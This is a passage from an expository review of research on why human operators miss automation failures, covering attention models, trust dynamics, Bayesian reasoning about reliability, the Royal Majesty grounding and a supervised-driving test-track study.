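Besides changing priorities, Stasch and Mack scored participants after each trial on how often their eyes had moved from one task to another. The stable mode rewarded fewer switches and the flexible mode rewarded more. Participants may have learned to move their eyes in the way that earned points, whether or not they had adopted the goal.

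Some cockpits show the flight path as a tunnel through which the pilot steers, and a pilot might become so intent on the tunnel that they miss everything else. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), tested this with 40 pilots in a flight simulator. On the third of three landing approaches, a storm on the navigation display unexpectedly changed direction. Twelve of the 20 pilots with the tunnel display noticed the change, compared with 4 of the 20 who followed written heading and altitude commands.

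The tunnel probably helped by making flying easier, which left pilots more attention for the weather. Pilots who used it strayed an average of 15 metres from the path, compared with 203 metres for the others. Both groups had the same goal of following the path, but pilots without the tunnel had to work harder at it.

The severity of the storm had no detectable effect on how many pilots noticed its change of direction, although with so few pilots in each condition, only a large effect would have shown up. When a controller mentioned the severe storm, eight of ten pilots took the safer path, compared with four of ten when they had to spot it on the display. Part of this benefit came from the controller's message telling pilots to use the other approach. Still, the result illustrates a difficulty with silent failures, which is that a fault's importance cannot draw the attention of someone who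 does not know about the fault.

### Looking without noticing

Where operators look doesn't fully explain why they miss faults. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues placed the automated monitoring display directly over the manual tracking display, so that people could see both without moving their eyes. Automation still made people worse at detecting faults.

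In SEEV's terms, this arrangement makes looking at the gauges almost effortless. It also shortens the gap between looks so much that D/T, in the formula for catching a fault, no longer limits detection. The remaining factor is q, the chance that people notice a fault in front of them, which automation apparently lowered.

This looks like another case of the inattentional blindness that Kennedy and colleagues studied. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes between basketball players. A person in a gorilla suit walked through the middle of the game, fully visible, but about half of the viewers were looking for passes and didn't notice. Wickens and colleagues conclude that people are poor at noticing events that are unexpected, do not stand out and appear away from the centre of gaze. A trusted monitor's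 first miss is unexpected by definition, and a needle moving slightly out of range may not stand out much.

Superimposing the displays fixes only the last of these conditions. A person following a cursor through a set of gauges can look at a needle while attending to the cursor. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" in the life-support experiment, except that those students had deliberately opened the readings, whereas Duley's participants may never have attended to the gauges.

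Models that treat looking at a fault as noticing it will therefore overestimate how often people notice faults. In N-SEEV, for example, an event counts as noticed if the person's eyes reach it in time. A pilot who looked straight at a faulty gauge without registering the fault would be counted as having noticed it.

Gaze can also fail to follow expectancy. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people supervise automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. People looked about equally at all three throughout the experiment, although SEEV's assumptions imply that they should have looked most at the least reliable one. Their success at catching failures also hardly varied with reliability. Foroughi and colleagues suggest that people trust or distrust a set of automated displays as a whole.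 If so, a good record on one display could lead people to check a less reliable one too little.

The participants failed to catch the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. This fits the idea that people depend on a prompt, which only a false alarm provides. We can't tell from the even spread of gaze whether people looked at the misses without noticing them, because the spread is an average over time and they may have been looking at another display when each miss occurred.

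### Is it workload or the pull of other goals?

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that people have limited attention and miss things when a job demands most of it. On this view, any sufficiently demanding work would cause the same misses, whatever goals the operators were pursuing. They would miss faults even if they had not concluded that checking was a poor use of their time.

Several findings support this reading. Foroughi and colleagues' participants were worse at detecting automation failures when their workload was high. Iani and Wickens's pilots noticed more when flying was easier, though their goal was the same. In Stasch and Mack's study, people detected an average of 5.2 gauge events when the tracking task was reliably automated, compared with 4.8 when they tracked by hand.

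But workload doesn't easily explain the central finding about complacency. Molloy and Parasuraman found that automating the gauges made people worse at spotting faults. Lower workload should have made them better, since an operator with automated gauges has less to do than one who monitors them by hand while also steering and pumping fuel. Something must have led the participants to give the gauges less attention than they could have. Bowden and colleagues (2023) likewise found that people left spare capacity unused, which would be odd if they were overloaded.

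Competing goals may explain why operators miss a first failure, but so may the rarity of failures. People told to watch for a rare event tend to miss it even when they have no competing task, as Molloy and Parasuraman's vigilance group did. The SEEV model includes both influences, since rarity lowers expectancy and a more important competing task reduces the automated display's share of looks. Workload could make misses more likely by leaving less attention to divide.

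Most experiments can't separate these explanations because they change several things at once. Giving someone a tracking task adds effort, a goal and a second place to look. Even when an experiment changes only the tasks' priorities, people may work harder at a task that matters more. Stasch and Mack found that the control mode also affected mental workload.

A better experiment would compare work added by a separate task with work added to the monitoring itself. One group could supervise the automated gauges while doing a tracking task. Another could skip the tracking task but do mental arithmetic to tell whether each gauge was normal, with the difficulty adjusted until both groups reported the same workload. If workload in general causes the misses, both groups should miss about as many automation failures. If competing goals cause them, the tracking group should miss more, because the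 arithmetic keeps the other group's attention on the gauges. Each group would also need a comparison group that did the same tasks but monitored by hand, since a fault is harder to spot on a gauge that takes arithmetic to read.

A further check would be to vary how much people are paid for accurate tracking while holding the difficulty constant. If competing goals matter, people who are paid more should go longer between looks at the gauges. The experimenter would also have to measure effort, because higher pay might make people try harder overall.

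A second failure would also help distinguish competing goals from overload, if participants learned about the first. They should do better on the second if competing goals caused the first miss, but probably not if they were overloaded, as Kennedy and colleagues suggested of the people who flew by hand.

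## What does a run of correct performance teach the operator?

In the SEEV model, researchers choose a number for how strongly someone expects an event on a display. Real operators form that expectation from what they know about the automation and how it has behaved so far. Their trust changes with the expectation and is easier to track, because researchers can ask them to rate it as they work.

### How trust rises and falls

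In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment that is often the starting point for later work on trust in automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the task, a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could run automatically or by hand. Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly after trials with a reliable pump and fell sharply after the two faults.

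Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, which multiply out to:

T(now) = 0.570 T(last) − 0.740 F(now) + 0.296 F(last) + 0.062 P(now) − 0.013 P(last)

T is trust on the current or previous trial. F is the size of the fault, from 0 for no fault to 4 for a pump that is off by 35%. P is the system's performance as a percentage of the best possible.

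Suppose one fault of the largest size occurs and performance stays the same. Trust immediately falls by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points. On the next trial, 0.570 of that loss (1.69 points) carries over, but the term for the previous fault adds back 1.18, leaving trust only 0.50 points below where it started. The gap shrinks to 0.29 and then 0.16 over the following two trials. If performance also drops by 20 points during the fault, trust falls by 4.2 points and is still about 0.95 points below its starting level one trial later.

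According to the equation, trust falls all at once after a fault, then regains most of the loss on the first good trial and the rest over several trials. The common summary of this research, that trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, therefore overstates how slow the recovery is.

The equation also treats all faults of a given size alike, so the first fault lowers trust no more than the tenth does. Because faults began at only two points in the session, the experiment was not a strong test of whether first faults affect trust differently from later ones. The faults were also easier to notice than a silent miss, because the pump's rate fluctuated around the value the operator had set.

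The life-support experiment gives a better comparison of first and second failures. Before each half-hour block and at the end, Manzey and colleagues asked students how much they trusted the diagnostic aid, hiding the question among 17 others. Among students whose aid gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row, trust rose over the first three blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end then lowered it to slightly below its starting level.

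Trust fell sharply among students whose aid failed at the outset, and it was still low after five correct diagnoses. It rose over the next ten but did not reach the other group's level. A second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. The theory predicts this smaller second drop, but Lee and Moray's equation does not. However, trust was also lower before the second failure, so it had less room to fall.

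Manzey and colleagues estimated that students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. The figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after 15.

Trust does not always recover when automation improves. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a researcher's account of their own study, describes automation that improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials. Users' trust kept falling throughout, even after the automation had stopped making errors. One explanation in the account is that people learned early that their own judgement was better and stopped considering the advice. If so, they would have seen little evidence of the improvement. The automation was unreliable from the start, so the study shows how lasting the effects of a bad start can be, but it is weaker evidence about a first failure after a good start.

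### Does checking follow trust?

The results only partly fit the idea that trust controls checking, which predicts that the life-support students would check less as their trust grew. Students who had experienced an early failure kept up their extra checking even as their trust recovered. Students who had not experienced a failure increasingly trusted the aid over three blocks, but did not significantly reduce their checking of the necessary readings.

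Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. That may be right, but both groups checked thoroughly and the session lasted only two hours, so the experiment could easily have missed a slow decline over months of use.

Their earlier experiment, with 56 students, did find a decline, but in a different kind of check, of readings that were useful for confirming a diagnosis but not strictly necessary. Students opened fewer of these over three 40-minute blocks with an aid that was almost always right, while they continued to make about 93.5% of the necessary checks. This is hard to call complacent, because they learned which checks they could drop and still be able to catch a wrong diagnosis.

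Students were less thorough when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, which needed two readings, and 91.1% for the most complex, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the result. Students whose aid was the most automated, carrying out repairs by itself, skipped the most steps on the complex faults. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions.

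More awkwardly for the theory, the students who later followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had spent as long on each reading while the aid was right as the students who later caught the error. The two groups differed only when the diagnosis was wrong, when those who caught the error slowed down over the readings, as if something did not fit, and those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Eleven of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had made every necessary check.

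The run of correct diagnoses seems to have made these students check less attentively rather than less often, which is the "looking-but-not-seeing" problem again.

### How much should one failure change an operator's mind?

A simple calculation shows what a perfectly rational operator would learn from a clean record. Suppose the operator begins with no idea how often a monitor fails and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The operator then uses Bayes' theorem to update this belief after each trial. After k failures in n trials, the expected failure rate is:

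(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 98 trials without a failure, the operator expects the monitor to fail 1% of the time.

| Record | Expected failure rate | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 98 successes | 1/100 = 1.00% | |
| 98 successes, then 1 failure | 2/101 = 1.98% | 98% |
| 98 successes, then 2 failures | 3/102 = 2.94% | 49% |
| 98 successes, then 3 failures | 4/103 = 3.88% | 32% |

Each failure raises the estimate by nearly one percentage point, but the first almost doubles it and each later one raises it by a smaller proportion. The first failure therefore has a special status even without any effect of attention or emotion.

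One failure roughly doubles the estimated chance of failure, whether it follows 8 successes (10% to 18%) or 998 (0.1% to 0.2%). In percentage points, though, the increase is smaller after a longer run, so a rational operator with years of good experience should treat one failure as a small correction.

Whether a doubling of the expected failure rate changes behaviour depends on how much the operator loses by checking. An operator who weighs losses should check when the expected failure rate is higher than the loss from a check divided by the loss from a missed failure. If that ratio is 1.5%, the first failure moves the operator from never checking to always checking, and the second changes nothing. If the ratio is 0.5%, the operator was already checking before the first failure. If it is 5%, they will not start until the fifth failure.

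So a doubling causes a large shift only in people who were already close to their threshold. In a group, the result depends on how the thresholds are spread. If they are spread evenly in percentage points, each failure pushes about the same number of people past their thresholds. If they are spread evenly proportionally, so that as many people have thresholds between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, the first failure pushes about 1.7 times as many people past their thresholds as the second, which would be a modest first-failure effect of sorts.

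The first failure raises the expected failure rate much more under a different starting belief. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the monitor never fails, and otherwise has the uniform prior. After 98 successes, they will be 99% sure that it never fails and will expect a failure rate of only 0.01%. After one failure, they know that it can fail, and the expected rate rises to 1.98%, nearly 200 times higher. A second failure raises it by about half, as it does under the uniform prior alone.

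Wickens and colleagues suggest that a first failure differs in kind from later ones. One possible explanation is that people handle first failures badly because they had assumed the automation was infallible. But the students in the life-support study did worse at a first failure even though the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect. Perhaps they did not really believe the warning.

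If operators come to believe that the automation is infallible, a longer run of correct performance should make them more certain and the first failure harder to catch. The life-support experiment found no sign of this, though it compared only runs of 5 and 20 correct diagnoses.

Both calculations assume that the operator knows the outcome of every trial. An operator can't learn how often a monitor misses engine faults from an hour in which none occur. Suppose the monitor appears to have handled 98 faults, but the operator confirmed only 24 of those successes. An operator who disregards the unconfirmed cases should expect a failure rate of 1/26, or 3.8%, while one who counts all 98 as successes will expect 1%. Operators who check less therefore learn less about the automation, even though its record seems to keep improving.

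### Changing the expectation without the experience

People who expect failures have usually experienced some, so it is hard to tell whether the expectation or the experience makes them more watchful. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, separated the two by setting the expectation through instructions. Their participants controlled simulated air traffic, either by themselves or with automation that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. The automation missed one conflict and otherwise worked correctly.

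The instructions described the automation's reliability as either constant or variable. They also led participants to expect either high or low reliability at the time of the single failure. Before that failure, the automation performed flawlessly for all participants.

Participants were better at detecting the failure when they expected reliability to be low. None of them had seen the automation fail before, so the improvement could not have come from practice at handling failures or from learning what one looked like. This is good evidence for one part of the first-failure theory, that expecting failure helps people catch it.

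Participants who expected high reliability trusted the automation more. Trust also increased with time on the task before the failure. Experience therefore added to the effect of the instructions, even though the automation had only worked as promised.

The result seems to conflict with the life-support experiment, in which a fifth of students followed a first wrong diagnosis despite a warning. What people were told may explain the difference. A general warning that an aid is imperfect applies equally to every diagnosis, so it gives no reason to check one more carefully than another. People who know that the automation is currently more likely to fail have a reason to check it at that moment. The experiments also used different tasks and failures, which could also explain the difference.

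Bowden and colleagues' other results are harder to explain by competing goals. Automation lowered workload, but participants did no better on the remaining manual tasks and reported feeling more disengaged. If those tasks had been pulling attention away from the automation, one would expect participants to do better on them. Instead, participants seem to have left the spare capacity unused.

This counts against a strong version of the competing-goals account, in which people monitor less to perform better elsewhere. It also makes any reduction in monitoring harder to defend as a sensible use of time in Moray and Inagaki's sense, since the time freed produced no measurable improvement. A weaker version is still plausible, in which people may keep looking at their manual tasks because those tasks keep requiring responses, even when another look has no benefit.

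The manual tasks may also have been too easy to show an improvement. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, used a similar simulation, and participants were almost perfectly accurate at accepting aircraft into their sector and handing them off as they left. If the same was true in the 2023 experiment, spare attention could hardly have raised accuracy, though it might still have made responses faster. A better test would use a manual task with constant room for improvement, such as tracking.

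### When the automation gradually gets worse

When a monitor that has worked perfectly misses a fault, the operator has one clear event to learn from, if they notice it. Many automated aids instead make occasional errors throughout their use, and only the frequency changes. The operator then has to decide whether a few extra errors are bad luck or a sign that the aid has deteriorated.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an aid's reliability must fall before people report the decline. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of the aid's outputs and pressed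 a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable. Each person completed 12 scenarios.

By the end of the 100 trials, an aid that started at 90% had to lose an estimated 4.59 points before there was a 50% chance that a participant had reported a failure. An aid that started at 75% had to lose 2.52 points. A better record seems to have made people slower to recognise a decline.

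The fitted curves suggest a different reading. They also give the chance that a typical participant reported a failure when reliability had not changed at all:

| True loss of reliability | Reported a failure, aid started at 75% | Reported a failure, aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the less reliable aid, nearly a third of typical participants would have reported a decline that had not happened. They needed less evidence partly because they were more willing to press the button. Participants with the more reliable aid made far fewer false reports and were at least as good at recognising a large drop. So a good record made people more cautious about reporting a failure but no worse at telling a deteriorating aid from a stable one.

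A sensible observer would do roughly the same. A five-point drop from 90% increases the errors in 100 trials from about 10 to 15, whereas a drop from 75% increases them from about 25 to 30. The first increase is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation. But participants missed a five-point drop more often when the aid had started at 90%, so caution is still a disadvantage when the loss is small and the consequences are serious.

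The early estimates are less certain. After 20 trials, the estimated thresholds were 15.67 points for the 90% aid and 18.16 for the 75% aid, both well beyond the largest loss any participant encountered. The difference between the two became statistically clear only at 80 trials.

Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment knew they were looking for a decline and examined every output, so it concerns how people interpret errors they have seen. An operator with competing tasks would see only some of the errors and would presumably take longer to notice a change. The errors were also not first failures in the usual sense, because even the better aid made about six errors in 60 training trials.

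How well people judge an aid's reliability should also depend on how much they have used it and how noticeable its errors are. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines both. In the Bayesian calculation, exposure determines n, the number of trials, and noticeable errors help the operator count k, the number of failures, correctly. Misses can go unnoticed, which makes the operator's count too low. An operator who overlooks half of an aid's misses could use it for years and still think it fails half as often as it does.

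### Does trust predict who misses a failure?

Trust ratings are good at predicting whether people use automation. In Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, operators' trust in the pasteurisation plant's automatic controllers, their confidence in running the plant by hand, and their individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the automation. (Lee and Moray gave a 1994 journal article the same title.) In another of the dissertation's experiments, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

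There is only weak evidence that people who trust automation more miss more of its failures. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found a link between trust and failure detection only after pooling two experiments, and Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found none.

Small samples may account for some of this. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-tracking records cover 24 people, and an experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.54 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with the same probability would take about 85 people. A single-failure experiment needs even more people, because each person's result is only a hit or a miss. Pooling experiments is a reasonable response, but a link that appears only in the pooled data is unlikely to be strong enough to identify the individuals who will miss a failure.

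In a much larger study, Griffiths and colleagues asked 204 students to rate their trust every three minutes while they supervised air traffic automation that missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students who trusted the automation more than others did were no more or less likely to catch its misses. But when a student's trust rose by one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch the next miss were 1.36 times higher.

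This is the opposite of what the first-failure theory predicts, and it conflicts with an earlier study by the same team, in which people responded more slowly to misses after their trust had risen. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better understanding of when the automation will fail. Practice may also explain the result, since students may have become both more trusting and more skilled as the session went on, and the statistical models, as described, did not adjust for how late each failure came. In separate analyses, the link appeared among students whose automation highlighted possible conflicts but not among those whose automation resolved them.

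Students whose automation resolved conflicts by itself trusted it more than the other group trusted theirs, and took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the conflicts it missed. The two systems also gave students different things to do and look at, so this comparison doesn't show that trust caused the delay. Within each group, neither a student's overall trust nor changes in it predicted how quickly they responded.

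The timing of the trust rating also matters, because people who noticed a failure will probably report less trust afterward than people who missed it. Trust and detection will then be correlated even if trust did not affect who noticed. Ratings taken before a failure, like those Griffiths and colleagues used, avoid this problem for the first failure, but for later failures they still reflect how people interpreted the earlier ones.

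Trust is also likely to be only weakly linked to catching failures for a more basic reason. People can consult their trust when deciding whether to run a pump automatically, but catching a silent failure depends on whether they happen to look within a few seconds and take in what they see. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, 63% of the variation in whether students caught a miss was within individuals rather than between them, so the same student often caught one and overlooked another. Workload predicted these lapses better than trust did. When a student's workload rose by one point above their own average, the odds of catching the next miss fell by a factor of 1.75.

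## Does the effect extend to automation that behaves consistently?

The engine monitor in the opening example works perfectly and then malfunctions, but other automation is more consistent. A spam filter might let through one bad message in eight, month after month. A car's driver-assistance system might never brake for stationary objects, because its designers left that job to the driver.

The filter has a constant success rate, but nobody can predict which message it will let through next. The car responds to a given situation the same way every time, but its success rate depends on the road. It makes no errors on a clear motorway and could make several on a street where vans stop in the lane. Automation can be consistent in one of these senses and not the other, so each kind of consistency needs its own evidence.

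### A success rate that never changes

The main evidence on constant success rates comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which reports two experiments with forty people in total. In the main experiment, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions, while automation dealt with malfunctions on the engine gauges. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, and participants had to catch any that the automation missed. Depending on the group, the automation caught 14 in every block (87.5%), caught 9 in every block (56.25%), or alternated between the two rates.

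People detected 33% of the automation's failures when its success rate was constant and 82% when the rate alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the success rate varied. A constant rate reduced detection only when people had other work to do, as the competing-goals account would predict.

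The account has more trouble with the number of failures that each group met:

| Automation's success rate | Failures per block | Failures in the first 20 minutes | Failures in all four sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | 9 | 54 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 7 | 14 | 84 |

If the two constant groups were the same size, the group with 84 failures detected at most 66% of them, even if people with the better automation missed every failure. That is well below the 82% detected by people whose automation varied. The group with 84 failures would have been the most watchful if people had looked at the gauges as often as the failure rate justified, so a low failure rate can't be the whole explanation for poor monitoring.

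Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", an attitude that people form when they first meet something in a particular setting and that strengthens each time they meet it again in the same way. In a 1981 experiment, Chanowitz and Langer had students read about an invented perceptual disorder and later told them they had it. Students who had considered the material irrelevant to them when they first read it did worse on a test of the supposed disorder than those who had been given a reason to think it through.

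Applied to automation, the idea is that operators form a view of the system early and then stop examining it. If its success rate stays constant, they have no reason to reconsider, whereas an alternating rate keeps giving them one. In the life-support experiment, students who met a failure at the start kept up their extra checking even after their trust had recovered. This fits the idea, since they may have decided early that the aid needed checking.

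But people whose automation missed seven malfunctions in the first ten minutes can hardly have decided that it was dependable. If they committed to any belief, it was that they knew how the automation behaved. That is different from trusting it, and would explain why people can monitor even poor automation badly.

A simpler explanation is that changes attract attention. When a monitor goes from two failures in a block to seven, the extra errors warn the operator. Each switch to lower reliability might then work like a small first failure, restoring checking for a while. If so, detection should jump soon after each switch and then decline, whereas it should stay fairly level if variation prevents people from forming a fixed attitude at all. The overall figure of 82% is consistent with either pattern.

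Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) reproduced the basic result after moving the automated gauges to the centre of the screen, in case people had been neglecting them because they were off to one side. Participants still monitored poorly when the automation's success rate was constant at 87.5% and well when it alternated. The experiment had only 12 participants, six in each condition, and came from the same researchers using the same kind of simulation, so it adds less evidence than an independent replication would.

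Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that people monitored automation less well as it became more reliable. Constant reliability and high reliability may each make monitoring worse, and a system that has never failed has both.

### Why this is weak evidence about first failures

Even the better automation failed twice in every block, so people using it met their first failure within ten minutes. The difference between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. The 1993 result therefore concerns later failures almost entirely. It supports the claim that people miss failures when a system has behaved predictably, but it doesn't show whether they are more likely to miss the first failure than later ones.

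It is also a problem for the last step in the first-failure theory, that discovering a failure restores checking. Someone who caught a third of the better automation's 24 failures discovered eight and still missed 16, so knowing about a failure was apparently not enough to keep them watchful.

This could be consistent with the theory if people react to departures from what they expect, rather than to failures as such. The first failure after a clean record is unexpected, but the ninth failure of a monitor that has always failed about twice every ten minutes confirms what the operator already believed and gives them no reason to look more often.

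The same interpretation also fits single-failure experiments, in which reliability stays constant at 100% until the single failure. In these experiments, the failure coincides with the departure from what operators expect, although the two can occur separately.

### Automation that follows its design

The first-failure theory does not require a malfunction. Operators could also stop checking a system that works as its designers intended, and so miss the first situation in which its designed behaviour conflicts with their goal.

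This is an inference from the theory, not an experimental finding, though general accounts of perception give it some support. *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2017) applies to driving the idea that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and works to reduce its prediction errors. On that account, a broken sensor and an unfamiliar but correct response by the car can produce the same kind of prediction error.

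A malfunction often leaves something visibly wrong, such as a needle out of range. When automation follows its design, however, every display may look normal, and the operator will see a problem only if they know what the automation should be doing instead. This lowers q, the chance that a look reveals the problem, in the formula for catching a fault, q × D/T. If D/T is 25% and q is only 0.1 because the operator doesn't understand the system's limits, they will catch 2.5% of problems. Looking twice as often raises that to 5%, while learning what to look for, so that q becomes 0.8, raises it to 20%.

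Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" when a system follows its design but does something the operator did not expect. A common cause is confusion about which mode the system is in. On some autopilots, the same dial sets either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. At 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 800 feet a minute. If a pilot intends that angle but the autopilot is in rate mode, entering the same digits can make the plane descend at 3,300 feet a minute, even though the autopilot is working as designed.

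Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, attribute mode confusion to the number of modes and the complicated conditions for switching between them, often automatically. Poor monitoring could add to the confusion, since a pilot who looks away may miss a mode change. But a pilot who sees the change may still not know its consequences.

Inattention explains little about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The aircraft's MCAS system pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off, and the flaps were fully retracted. In both accidents the sensor reading was wrong from the start of the flight. MCAS did nothing until the other two conditions also held, and then repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its logic required. The pilots had no display of the sensor reading. Van Paassen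 and colleagues describe them as busy with many other alarms and instrument errors caused by the same sensor. Monitoring MCAS more closely would have helped the pilots only if they could have seen what it was responding to.

These "surprise" cases are an awkward match for the theory, because a surprised operator has noticed something and the theory concerns events that people overlook. If automation quietly does the wrong thing and no harm follows, nobody reports a surprise.

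### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is the main account.

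About an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. This was an ordinary hardware failure. What followed was automation doing what its makers and owner had set it up to do:

1. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's compass and speed without correcting for wind or current. The cruise line had configured it to do so whenever it lost the satellites.
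2. The receiver chirped for one second, put the letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen, and marked its data as invalid.
3. The autopilot went on steering by that data. Its manufacturer had not programmed it to read the marker, because the designers expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields.
4. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Both now relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they drifted together and the alarm stayed silent.

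For about 33 hours the ship drifted off its track at an average of half a nautical mile an hour, while the radar map showed it exactly on course.

Some of this looks like the first-failure effect. The GPS had performed well for more than three years, and the officers considered it better than the ship's other instruments. They had seen "SOL" and "DR" before, when the signal was briefly poor, but the loud position alarm had usually sounded then and the radar map had jumped about. As far as their testimony shows, this was the first time the GPS had dropped out without the alarm. The NTSB concluded that they had come to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and no longer watched for the letters on the receiver.

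Other work did not keep the officers from looking at the receiver, however. Every hour they read coordinates from it to plot the ship's position on a chart, and the letters were on the same screen. They knew what the letters meant but did not take them in, much as students in the life-support experiment opened the right readings without absorbing them. Plotting may have narrowed their attention to the numbers they needed. If so, it was a kind of competing goal, but a far weaker one than keeping a drifting marker on a target.

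Their other checks could not have revealed the error, however often they made them. The captain came to the bridge several times during a watch and compared the chart with the radar map, but both took their positions from the GPS, so they were bound to agree. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the ship's true position at the time of the grounding. The chief officer reported comparing it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and finding them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the two. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed, and had no reason to consult it because the GPS never appeared to fail.

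The officers had a wrong mental model, meaning they misunderstood how the system worked. They believed that any GPS trouble would be obvious and that a chart plotted from GPS positions was a check on the GPS. This misunderstanding also affected how they treated evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar at the expected time and place and assumed it was the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master otherwise, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights and then white water ahead, but the second officer did not act on either report.

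One accident can't show how common such errors are, and the testimony came from people whose conduct was under investigation. The NTSB also cited the 1993 experiment to support its view that people monitor automation poorly, so its finding on that point is partly an application of the theory and not independent confirmation of it.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

The *Royal Majesty* case combined a broken cable, poor displays and officers who ignored warnings. A Swedish test-track study, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), isolated the conflict between the automation's designed behaviour and the operator's goal much better. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later analysed 76 of the drivers in more detail.

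Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that appeared to drive itself behind another car, at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver hidden in the back seat actually controlled it. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable model of a stationary car or a garbage bag, about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver, who had about three seconds to steer or brake.

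The car was working as intended. The researchers had told drivers beforehand that it could not handle everything and that they had to intervene when necessary, for example when there were objects in the lane. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore distinguish such a declared limitation from a failure in which a system stops working as intended.

*How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports that 21 of the 76 drivers crashed. Victor and colleagues reported that these drivers were looking at the object when they crashed. The drivers had no second task, and the car issued reminders if they looked away for too long. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change the crash rate. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

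Drivers showed surprise earlier when the object was a car than when it was a bag, presumably because a car is easier to see, but they did not steer any earlier. If the difficulty had been noticing the object, earlier surprise should have led to earlier steering. Many drivers seem to have seen the object and waited for the Volvo to deal with it.

Waiting is dangerous because there is no clear moment at which a car fails to brake. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 19 metres a second. Suppose a driver needs one second to respond, and the car then needs 24 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who responds at once starts braking with about 41 metres left and stops in time. A driver who first waits a second to see whether the car will brake starts with about 21 metres left, and hits the object unless they steer around it.

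The drivers' belief was understandable, though wrong. For half an hour they had watched the car keep a steady distance from the vehicle in front. They had met no stationary obstacles in that time, so their experience was evidence only about following another car. In the Bayesian calculation, an operator who has seen no trials should expect a failure rate of 1/2, while one who has seen 98 trials without a failure should expect 1/100. Drivers who treated following a car and avoiding an obstacle as the same sort of task would use 1/100 for obstacles when they should have used 1/2. The drivers misjudged what their experience covered, and instructions to the contrary did not correct them.

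Attention still had some influence. In the 30 minutes before the event, 70% of the drivers who later crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead. This may have left them less prepared, or it may have resulted from the same belief, since people who expect the car to handle everything have less reason to watch the road.

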